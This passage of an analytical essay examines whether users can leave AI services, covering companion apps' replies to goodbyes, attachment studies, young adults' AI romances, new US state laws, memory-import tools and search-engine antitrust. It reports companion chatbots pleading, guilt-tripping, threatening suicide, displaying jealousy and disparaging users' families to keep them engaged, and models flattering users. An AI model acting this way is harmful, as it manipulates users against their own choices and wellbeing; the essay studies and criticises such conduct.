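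Actual disclosure is easier to check than willingness, but it may not weaken the influence. Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had, and flattery worked equally well on both groups. Open persuasion can also be very effective, as the 21-point shift from one conversation about basic income showed. Disclosure is still worthwhile if its purpose is to let people decide for themselves, since they may know an argument's aim and still find it convincing. Knowing the aim also lets them leave because of it. A caller on the benefits line gains much less from disclosure, because they have to stay even after learning about the slant.

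The label in that experiment showed readers who had written the reply, but not that the reply would have taken their side whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might turn against a flattering chatbot once they could see the flattery, as they do with a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Researchers could test this by telling half the users at the start that the chatbot has instructions to agree with them, then comparing how many in each half come back.

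## Whether attached users can leave companion apps

Someone who learns that a chatbot has instructions to agree with them can stop using it. That is harder for a person who talks to the same companion every night and thinks of it as a partner. Leaving takes a second and is free, but the user loses company, a routine, and the feeling that somebody knows them. Anyone applying the exit standard has to count these losses and separate those that come with leaving any close relationship from those that exist only because the app makes leaving unpleasant.

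### What apps reply to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to chatbots before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. So the most absorbed users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond.

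The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had an AI model play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each app and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described the companion holding the user back by force.

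On PolyBuzz, 59 per cent of replies used at least one of these tactics, compared with 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, used none of the tactics in its 200 replies, and including it lowers the average to 31 per cent. Flourish is a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. Two of the paper's authors classified the replies. They had expected Flourish to do well, but they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

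Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave. The other apps pressed users to stay after only four messages, so a long relationship can't explain their replies. But the test can't show whether anyone at these companies intended them. The replies could have come from training, the company's instructions, or a user who had written a clingy character. Under Graff's negligence standard, a company would be responsible for such replies once it should have known about them, even if it didn't intend them.

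De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, then sent one of three prewritten goodbyes. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. Participants could then end the conversation by pressing a button or continue for up to ten more minutes.

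| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | None | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
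| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim of need ("Please don't leave") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

*Some replies on the apps used more than one tactic, and 3 per cent ignored the goodbye. The last column comes from a separate experiment.*

People's answers to a questionnaire suggest that the hint kept them chatting by making them curious, while the other lines made some of them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not keep them there. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent they replied politely, as if to avoid hurting Jessie's feelings. When Jessie pleaded, one person told her to take care of herself. In a second experiment, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

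These results are limited evidence about real companion users. The participants were paid and had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The researchers told them when to say goodbye, so many may not have wanted to leave. Even the most effective tactic kept them for less than two minutes on average, and most people would also wait if a friend on the phone had one more thing to say. An attached user might stay much longer, or might have heard the same line many times and learned to ignore it. If the tactic kept working equally well, someone who said goodbye once a day would spend about eight extra hours a year in the app.

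Eight hours a year is too little to count as captivity. A better objection is that the companion's reply to a goodbye targets the user's decision to leave, as the online casino's free bets do. Users can avoid the reply by closing the app without saying goodbye, but those most likely to say it are the ones who feel they owe the companion some courtesy.

### Which tactics drive people away

If companies behave well because they fear losing users, clingy replies should drive users away. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by showing 1,137 other people a short exchange from an invented app and asking whether they would stop using it. The last column of the table gives the results. People were much more inclined to quit when the app tried to restrain the user, claimed to need them or pressed them to answer. Some participants in the earlier experiment discussed it on Reddit, and one compared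 Jessie to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

The hint held people longest, but it didn't make them want to quit any more than a neutral farewell did. They rated it as more manipulative, though this apparently didn't bother them much. A company that tracked when users quit and dropped every tactic that drove them away would therefore keep the one that delays them most. So the ability to leave probably protects people from companions that grab their arm or beg, but not from those that are good at holding their interest.

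This experiment is limited too, because participants only read an exchange and said what they would do. Actual users may resent a plea less because they are fond of the character making it, or more because they hear it repeatedly.

### Wanting a companion without liking it

The argument that staying is evidence of approval assumes that people like what they keep going back to. Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting, and a person can want something without liking it, as when a smoker craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them.

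*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that looked for this separation. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each participant used one of five versions of the same model throughout, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers made these versions by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity, which is harder for users to override than a written instruction.

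In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among those with a warm version. Participants also felt less and less understood by the AI, especially if it was warm. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

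This matters for exit because a user can come to like a companion less and still put up with more from it. In the earlier example, the service was worth 50 to the user, an alternative was worth 40, and the burden of leaving was 5, so the service could impose a loss of up to 15 before the user left. Suppose that after a month the service is worth only 47, but the burden of leaving has risen to 12. The service could then impose a loss of up to 19 before the user left.

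But the changes in the trial were small. Sadness about conversations ending was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. Some of it may have been ordinary sadness about an ending. Novelty also wears off while attachment grows in human relationships. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a good relationship come to feel better understood, and these participants didn't.

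People liked the moderately warm versions best and became most attached to them, while the warmest version put some of them off. A company that adjusted its chatbot to please users in short tests would probably make it moderately warm, without anyone deciding to make it addictive. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already slightly warm. Attachment is also not limited to companion apps. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

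### Sixteen romances

To learn what leaving is like for someone who believes they are in love, Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people whose romance with an AI began when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats.

A 21-year-old woman chose a character on Character.AI from a book she didn't know, in which he was possessive. He told her to change her dress before a party, and when she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but she was so frightened that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. While another woman was visiting her human boyfriend, she got notifications asking why she was with someone else. A third woman's AI boyfriend blocked her after arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

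*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a second paper on the same 16 people, reports that seven of them had broken up with their companion and five of the seven went back. Some returned because they were lonely again. One woman couldn't stay away for more than a few days and said it felt "like taking drugs". A man who returned after about a year thought he would need his companions less if he had a partner or more to do.

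Others left without much trouble. A student lost interest once his exams were over. A woman who had wanted distraction after a break-up spent more time with her friends, felt better and deleted the app.

The study had only sixteen participants, some recruited because they had posted about their companions online, so it can't show how often any of this happens. But their accounts suggest that what people have outside the app matters at least as much as anything in it. Those who left easily had something else to go to, which makes it worse when a companion disparages the alternatives. When one woman's parents wouldn't support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stand by her even if nobody else understood. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully and stop trying to deepen a relationship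 faster than the user does.

### Endings that users didn't choose

Companies can also end these relationships. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and users described their companions as cold or "lobotomized". Later that year the Soulmate app shut down, and some users held digital funerals. After a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, which some users called "absolute hell". The #Keep4o protesters had a similar complaint about ChatGPT. Leaving could not have prevented these losses, since users would only have lost their companions sooner.

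Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people cope with such endings. They used an AI model to pick out about 86,500 Reddit posts that might be about losing a companion, and read about 800 of them closely. Many users blamed the company and believed the companion they loved was still there, trapped behind new restrictions. People who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. One kept feeding old conversations into new chats, watched the companion fail again each time, and wrote that they couldn't stop.

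Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find it easier to move on. One said that a companion had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. They left because they wanted to live that life offline, though leaving hurt. A user who chooses to leave at least knows what happened and that it is over, while one whose companion turns cold overnight can't tell whether it is a fault, a new policy or a permanent change.

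This doesn't prove that choosing an ending makes it easier to bear. People who choose to leave may already have been more ready to go, and those who post about it may want to tell a story of recovery. The paper's overview of common patterns also lists repeated attempts to fix things as a frequent response to endings that users chose, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they move on more easily.

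Companion relationships are hard to end partly because they have no natural endpoint, whereas human friends move away, get busy or fall out. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that an AI companion can wait forever, so users who stop talking to it may feel they have abandoned it. The paper quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it.

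Knox and colleagues find a possible remedy in the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Neglected ones died, which upset the children who owned them, but some that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and moved out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and sketch a cloud-shaped companion that is meant to be temporary. When a shy user manages to contact a friend, the companion suggests that this might be a good time to say goodbye.

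If a company writes an ending into a companion app, it takes the decision to leave away from the user, however kindly the companion words it. Someone who is housebound and happy with a companion shouldn't have to give it up. Offering users an ending, which they can decline, avoids that problem.

### What it costs to leave anything good

Any account of exit has to allow for the good that companions can do people. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier experiments that talking to one relieves loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. Most of the 16 young people thought their relationship had helped them. One man calms himself by talking to his AI boyfriends when he has an autistic meltdown between therapy sessions. A woman takes her medication more reliably because her companion reminds her. Another says her companion's pep talks gave her the confidence to make friends at college.

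These accounts are self-reported, and people may be wrong about the causes. One man counted stopping his anxiety medication and therapy as a success, and the researchers could not check whether that was wise. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to wellbeing after a month, but they recruited a cross-section of the public, many of whom were not lonely. An evening's comfort may also be worth having even if it doesn't last.

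Defenders of companion apps can also argue that leaving should hurt. A widow's grief doesn't show that her marriage trapped her. If all pain at leaving counted against a relationship, the best friendships would look the most suspicious, and a companion that nobody would miss would pass the test.

An exit standard can't treat all exit costs alike. One useful test is whether the company could remove the cost without making the relationship worse for the user. It could easily remove a companion's threat of suicide, an invented quarrel that leads to a paywall, or a plea when the user tries to log off, but it could remove a user's sadness at losing a nightly conversation only by making the conversations worth less. Republican political theorists apply much the same test to parents' power over their children.

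Some cases are less clear. Friends often say "Already? Stay for one more drink," and most people are glad to hear it. Users may want something similar from a companion. One of the 16 told her AI boyfriend during a quarrel that she was going to bed, and was even more upset when he just said goodnight, because he didn't seem to mind her going.

A friend who wants you to stay will miss you if you go, but will also need to end the conversation eventually. Many companion apps earn more when people stay longer, and they can send the same plea to stay to millions of users. It would be better to let adults choose a clingy companion in advance than to give everybody one by default. The woman who wanted her boyfriend to mind could then have one who did, and the woman who didn't know her character was jealous would not have had a jealous one unless she had chosen it.

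### Laws that protect leaving

American states have begun to regulate what an AI companion may do when someone tries to leave. The most specific rule is in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete their account. Companies must also try to stop the companion from prompting minors to come back for companionship, cutting them off from family and friends, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

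Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) reports that Washington's governor signed the bill in March and that it lets individuals sue. Oregon passed a companion law the same month, and both laws take effect on the same day, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) says that both laws do more than California's to prohibit manipulative ways of keeping users engaged.

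Washington's clause names tactics that users already dislike, and it clearly covers "Please don't leave." It is least clear about the tactic that held users longest, the hint of one more thing to say, because a companion can give that hint cheerfully, without simulating distress. A court might still count the hint as a statement designed to discourage breaks, which the law also restricts, or decide that the techniques the law lists are only examples.

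China's internet regulator proposed a simpler rule in December 2025, in draft measures on human-like AI. Companion services would have to offer an easy way to leave, avoid obstructing users who want to go, and stop promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword. The rule would cover both pleas and hints because it doesn't depend on what emotion the companion expresses, and it would not be limited to children.

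New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, covers much more than goodbyes. From 1 January 2027, it bans 12 kinds of chatbot feature for under-18s, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Before Hochul signed the bill, the law firm Fox Rothschild wrote that the banned features included outputs that imply a relationship with the user, make emotional appeals or flatter. A chatbot that obeyed all this could hardly be a companion to a 15-year-old. Companies face penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

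The two states also differ on children who hide their age. Washington's protections for minors apply only if the company knows that a user is under 18 or aims the product at minors, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 may get none of them. New York's ban also covers anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Adults in New York can therefore get a chatbot without the banned features by refusing to prove their age.

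Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the state's Business Council, which argued in May that the bill would in effect keep minors away from "increasingly essential" tools. The bill's definition is wide enough to cover most chatbots that can talk about anything. Teenagers could lose access to homework help if companies decide that shutting them out is cheaper than building a plainer version for them.

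### Why mainly children?

Adults get some protection. Washington requires companies to tell every user that a companion is artificial, at the start and at least every three hours, and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. New York has had similar rules for users of all ages since 2025, as Pluribus News reported when they passed. But these rules cover only disclosure and crisis help, and Washington's rule against making people feel guilty for leaving applies only to minors.

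There are decent reasons to treat children differently. Washington's legislature found that companions are more likely to confuse minors than adults about the difference between people and machines, and more likely to make them emotionally dependent. Even Taylor thinks exit hardly works for young children. American courts also tend to accept limits on speech to children that they would reject for adults. A state that told companies what a chatbot may say to a consenting adult might face the same free-speech objection as California's law on captive-audience meetings, although the courts have yet to settle how far free-speech protection extends to what chatbots say.

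These reasons explain why a state might ban romantic chatbots for 15-year-olds and allow them for 30-year-olds, but they explain much less well why the law should protect only minors from chatbots that interfere when users say goodbye. An adult who wants a romance with an AI isn't asking it to get in the way when they leave. The people Jessie delayed were 42 on average. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was 21, so Washington's clause wouldn't have covered her.

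A rule for adults could avoid most of the free-speech problem by regulating when a companion must stop, while leaving its opinions and personality alone. It could require the app to accept a user's goodbye the first time, unless the user had already chosen otherwise in the settings. Adults could still have jealous, needy or melodramatic companions, as long as they had chosen them.

Children need more than an app that doesn't pressure them to stay, because they often need someone else to remove it. A parent can delete an app that a ten-year-old can't give up, but only if the parent knows about it. Washington's rule against encouraging minors to keep things from their parents therefore protects a child's ability to leave as much as the rule about guilt does. The secrecy rule does less for teenagers who turned to a companion because of trouble at home. Most of the 16 young adults said they lacked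 supportive family relationships, and one described his mother as emotionally abusive.

The new laws may end relationships that attached teenagers would not have chosen to end. On 1 January 2027, companions in Washington and New York will have to stop acting like a boyfriend or girlfriend to a 16-year-old. If companies switch off the affection overnight, these teenagers could go through what Replika's users did in 2023, but at a younger age. The romances should still end, but companies should warn these users in December, explain that the law has changed and that the users have done nothing wrong, let them save their conversations, and tell them where they can find a person to talk to.

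## Whether users of dominant platforms have anywhere to go

Even if every app let users leave the first time they said goodbye, those users would still need somewhere better to go. In the earlier arithmetic, a user with no worthwhile alternative put up with a loss of 55, although leaving meant a loss of only 5. A claimant who calls Social Security is in that position. Users of a search engine, a social network or an AI assistant can usually name several rivals, but those rivals may be no use to them because moving takes too long, their friends won't move too, or the new service would influence them in the same way.

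### How people get stuck

*Lock-in* occurs when the expense or difficulty of leaving keeps people with a service they would otherwise leave. Often the obstacle is the work of switching. A firm that has trained 200 people on one accounting program has to retrain them if it changes supplier. The supplier knows this, so it can charge new customers little and raise the price once they depend on the program. An AI company could increase its influence in the same way, by offering new users a neutral assistant and adding product recommendations two years later.

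Network effects can lock people in even when switching takes no work. Suppose a messaging app is worth 1 to you for each of your 50 friends who use it, and a rival app has better privacy, which is worth 10 to each of you. If all 51 of you moved, everyone would gain 10. But anyone who moves alone gives up 50 to gain 10, so everyone stays with the worse app.

People also tend to keep the defaults on a new phone, which makes those defaults valuable. A company can go further and bundle a new product into one that people already use, as Meta did when it put its assistant into WhatsApp. Users can ignore the assistant, but to get rid of it they may have to leave the app where their contacts are.

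Chatbots used to be comparatively easy to leave. Most people use them alone, so they don't need to bring friends along when they switch, and early chatbots remembered nothing between conversations. Now the assistants have memories. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work* lists what Claude remembers, including the user's projects, the people and places in their life, and how they like to communicate. Google's Gemini can also draw on a user's email, photos and search history if they allow it. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* notes that people tend to stick with one chatbot to keep their history.

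Assistants that act for their users, known as *agents*, add another obstacle to switching. An agent that books travel and pays invoices needs sign-ins, permissions and routines. A replacement starts with none of these, and the user may not remember everything the old agent was doing.

### Moving from one assistant to another

A freelance designer who has used ChatGPT for two years and wants to move to Claude can follow the steps in Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. She copies a prompt that Claude supplies, pastes it into ChatGPT, and gets back a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about her, which she then pastes into Claude's settings. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over*, an advertisement for the tool, puts the time at under a minute.

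The prompt asks for her job, family, interests and projects, and for every correction she has made to the assistant's behaviour. But Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. If she moves to Gemini instead, she can also upload her old conversations, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

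| What she has built up in ChatGPT | If she moves to Claude | If she moves to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered facts and preferences | Copies and pastes them, but may lose personal details | Copies and pastes them |
| Two years of conversations | Not part of the memory import | Uploads them in files of up to 5 GB |
| Connected accounts | Connects them again | Connects them again |
| Custom chatbots she made | Rebuilds them | Rebuilds them |
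| The way the old model talked | Loses it | Loses it |
| OpenAI's copy of her data | Stays until she deletes it | Stays until she deletes it |

These tools make leaving much easier, because a tool that helps users move to one product also helps them leave another. Companies built them to attract each other's customers, without a regulator having to order it. Google launched its tools in March 2026 and was still promoting them that November in *ICYMI* (2026).

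The designer can use the prompt without OpenAI's permission, but she depends on ChatGPT to answer it fully. The prompt includes a request to confirm that the list is complete, and she has no good way to check the answer. A company that trained its assistant to leave things out would be a doorkeeper of the kind Pettit describes.

The summary may also carry over an influence she would be better off without. If she once told ChatGPT to stop criticising her designs, the summary is meant to include that instruction in her own words, so Claude may also hold back criticism from the start.

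Leaving a service can increase the number of companies that hold a user's data. If she imports her ChatGPT chats into Gemini, Google may use them to improve its services, including by training AI models, and OpenAI keeps the originals until she deletes them. According to MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026), the imports will probably matter a good deal to advertisers. She can delete the chats from both services, but that takes more effort than moving them did.

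How easily a user can switch also depends on where she lives. In April 2026, Google did not offer its import tool in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, although people there have stronger legal rights to move their data than Americans do.

Switching agents takes more care. OpenAI's *Import to Codex* explains how to move instructions, settings, saved procedures, projects and the last 30 days of chats from a rival agent to OpenAI's. Users may have to sign in to connected services again, and OpenAI tells them to review permissions before relying on the new set-up. This is good advice, because an agent that could only read the designer's invoices shouldn't gain the ability to pay them when it is moved.

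In August 2026, OpenAI added an option to keep such imports up to date automatically, according to the website KOCPC. The option works with only three rival agents, but people who can run two agents side by side can learn what the other one is like before deciding whether to leave.

### When everybody would rather leave together

An import tool doesn't help someone who stays on a platform because everyone else does. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept using theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

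The researchers then asked about an offer in which all the participants at the student's university would deactivate together. TikTok users would *pay* $24 on average for this, and Instagram users $6. Participants knew that the researchers might make them a real offer and hold them to their answers.

The average user would pay $24 to have nobody on campus use TikTok for four weeks, rather than use it along with everyone else. Being the only one to give it up would be $55 worse for that user than using it along with everyone else.

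| Four weeks in which | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| The student uses it like everyone else | −$24 | −$6 |
| Only the student gives it up | −$79 | −$53 |

A student who stays on TikTok is sensibly choosing −$24 over −$79. That choice doesn't show that the student approves of TikTok, because approval would mean preferring the second row to the first. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. It has the same structure as the neighbourhood app in Lazar's objection to exit, but the numbers here come from real users.

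These students can already deactivate an account in about a minute, so making it easier to leave wouldn't free them. They stay because life without the platform gets worse as more people join. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who still wished that a platform didn't exist why they used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason given by 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok. Companies can therefore win users by making it worse to stay away instead of improving the product. X, for example, hides full threads from people without an account.

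More than half of the students who used Instagram did not place a negative value on its existence, and the average of $6 for Instagram users is small. Answers also depended on the question. About 60 per cent of TikTok users would have paid something for the shared four-week break, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Many of them may have wanted a break from TikTok rather than an end to it. College students probably also care more than older people about what their friends are posting. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that organises group breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

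Chatbots may create fewer traps of this kind because people mostly use them in private. A trap is easiest to imagine where people compete. If most job applicants let an AI polish their letters, an applicant who doesn't may look careless, though all the applicants might prefer that nobody used AI this way.

### Habit, defaults and preference in web search

People can change search engines without leaving friends behind, yet Google has about 90 per cent of the world market. Google credits the quality of its results and says that competition is "only a click away". Its critics point to the $26 billion a year it spends to be the default. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment to separate these explanations in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers, 96 per cent of whom mainly used Google, and recorded their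 searches through a browser extension.

One group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users in this group chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Someone who judges approval by what people choose could conclude that these users approved of Google, since almost 99 per cent had actively chosen it.

Another group could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose again without any payment. Of the Google users, 58 per cent took the offer, and a third of those then kept Bing. That is about 19 in every 100, compared with one in 100 among people who had only been asked. Two thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected. So much of the loyalty to Google came from people who had never given the alternative a fair try. (More than half also said they had got used to Bing, so some may have swapped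 one habit for another.)

Another group got $10 to switch to Bing for two days and then heard nothing more about it. Two months later, 46 per cent of those who had accepted were still using Bing. When the researchers asked why, 38 per cent said they preferred it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Google benefits from the same kind of inertia wherever it is the default.

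Preference still explains most of Google's lead. About a quarter of its users wouldn't try Bing for two weeks even for $25. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were, Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11 to 24 per cent, leaving Google with about three quarters.

A smaller part of the experiment produced the most troubling result for the exit standard. For some people who had switched to Bing, the extension reversed the order of the search results, putting the least relevant at the top. They rated the results as clearly worse, yet Bing's share in this group fell by only about 3 percentage points. That drop may have been chance, though the true drop could be as large as 9 points. The earlier arithmetic depends on people leaving once they notice a large enough loss, but these people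 noticed a loss and most apparently didn't think it worth acting on.

The participants were better educated and richer than Americans in general, and switching may be harder on a phone. Microsoft shared data with the researchers. Three of them used to work at its research arm, and a fourth has consulted for Google. The method would still suit AI assistants well. A company that wanted to know whether its users approve of its assistant could pay some of them to use a rival for two weeks and see how many came back.

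### Would another assistant be any different?

Switching assistants protects people only if the new one doesn't influence them in the same way. It may not protect them from flattery, which Cheng and colleagues found in all 11 leading models they tested.

Political slant varies more. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw much more slant in OpenAI's models than in Google's, so switching would have made some difference. Asking a model to be neutral also reduced the perceived slant, and users can do that without switching.

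Models also give similar answers when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the replies compared time to either a river or a weaver. A user who asked three assistants for a new idea could easily get the same one three times and take the agreement as a sign that it is good.

Companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train on other models' output. They also reward answers that people rate highly, and people everywhere seem to like being agreed with. All these studies tested models that companies have since replaced, but these causes of similarity remain.

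Agreement between models can be harmless. If every assistant gives the same date for an election, that is probably because the date is right. Agreement is worrying when the shared answer is wrong or when reasonable people disagree about it.

Some influences differ sharply between products. Of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, only Flourish never responded manipulatively when a user said goodbye. A user who dislikes being begged to stay can therefore escape that by switching, but one who wants frank advice may find that every product flatters them. Whether users have a real alternative depends on which influence they want to escape. Lazar argues that a choice between two awful providers justifies neither, and this applies wherever every provider has the same fault.

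### Running a model at home

Anyone who distrusts all the AI companies can run a model on their own computer. The makers of *open-weight* models let people download the model and keep it. Nobody else can then read the conversations, change the model or withdraw it. If the #Keep4o protesters had been able to run GPT-4o on their own machines, OpenAI couldn't have taken it away.

Open-weight models used to be much worse than closed ones. By late 2026, the best of them were only a few months behind. Few people would notice that gap when asking for help with a letter.

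But the best open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. A model with a trillion *parameters*, the numbers it learns in training, fills 500 gigabytes of memory even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, and a good laptop has 32. Most people who want to run a model at home have to accept a much smaller and weaker one. They could also rent a large model from a hosting company. The host may be able to see their conversations, but if they dislike that host, they can often move to another and keep the same model.

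Owning a model doesn't remove the influence its maker trained into it. The models Cheng and colleagues tested for flattery included open-weight ones, and some models from China repeat the Chinese government's line on Taiwan. Skilled users can retrain a model, but most people can't. A model that nobody can update remotely also keeps its faults. Had people been running the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o at home, they would have had to notice the flattery and replace the model themselves.

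Running a model at home frees a user almost completely from a company's power, but much less from influence. Only people with the money and skill to set one up can do this, which is the problem Taylor raised about schools.

### The American case against Google

If users need somewhere to go, governments could try to create alternatives or make them easier to reach. The largest American attempt is the search case against Google, in which a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025, the same judge refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, and let it keep paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. But he banned exclusive deals, including for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

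Both sides have appealed. The government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), and the states that sued have made a similar request (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned and says that competing on merit never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

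In September 2026, another judge declined to break up Google in a separate case about its advertising business. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both judges found Google had broken the law but let it keep the means it had used to do so. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that several popular remedies would do little. A screen that asks new Chrome users to pick a search engine would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. If Bing got Google's data, the share of searches that lead to a click would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, though they call this part of their work more speculative. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 points but leave users worse off by $73 each per year, because many would be stuck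 with an engine they like less.

The most promising proposal is to start everyone on Bing and ask them later to choose a search engine. This would cut Google's share by 15 points without making users worse off overall. Google could fairly object that a court would be steering millions of people to its rival. A defender of exit might accept that steering, since the default would be easy to change and people would get the experience with Bing they need to make a real choice.

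### Europe's rules and the WhatsApp dispute

The European Union relies more on general rules. Since 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let people change default settings, remove most preinstalled apps and take their data elsewhere for free. The rules can also reduce choice, at least for a while. In June 2026, Apple said the Act had forced it to delay its new assistant, Siri AI, in the EU, but the European Commission rejected the accusation, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

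The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to change cloud providers. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for switching. This will mainly help businesses, such as a shop that runs its customer-service chatbot on a rented system. Individuals rely more on their GDPR right to take their data with them. That right covers what they have provided but probably not what a company has inferred about them, and an AI assistant's memory contains a good deal of both.

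The dispute over WhatsApp shows how a company can use one network to control another market. Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp, according to Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. Meta then shut out rival general-purpose assistants and kept its own. It later offered to let the rivals back for a fee that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called too high for them to survive.

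On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while it investigates the company (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a service that many European companies pay for (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The full decision rejects Meta's argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp, according to MLex's summary, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

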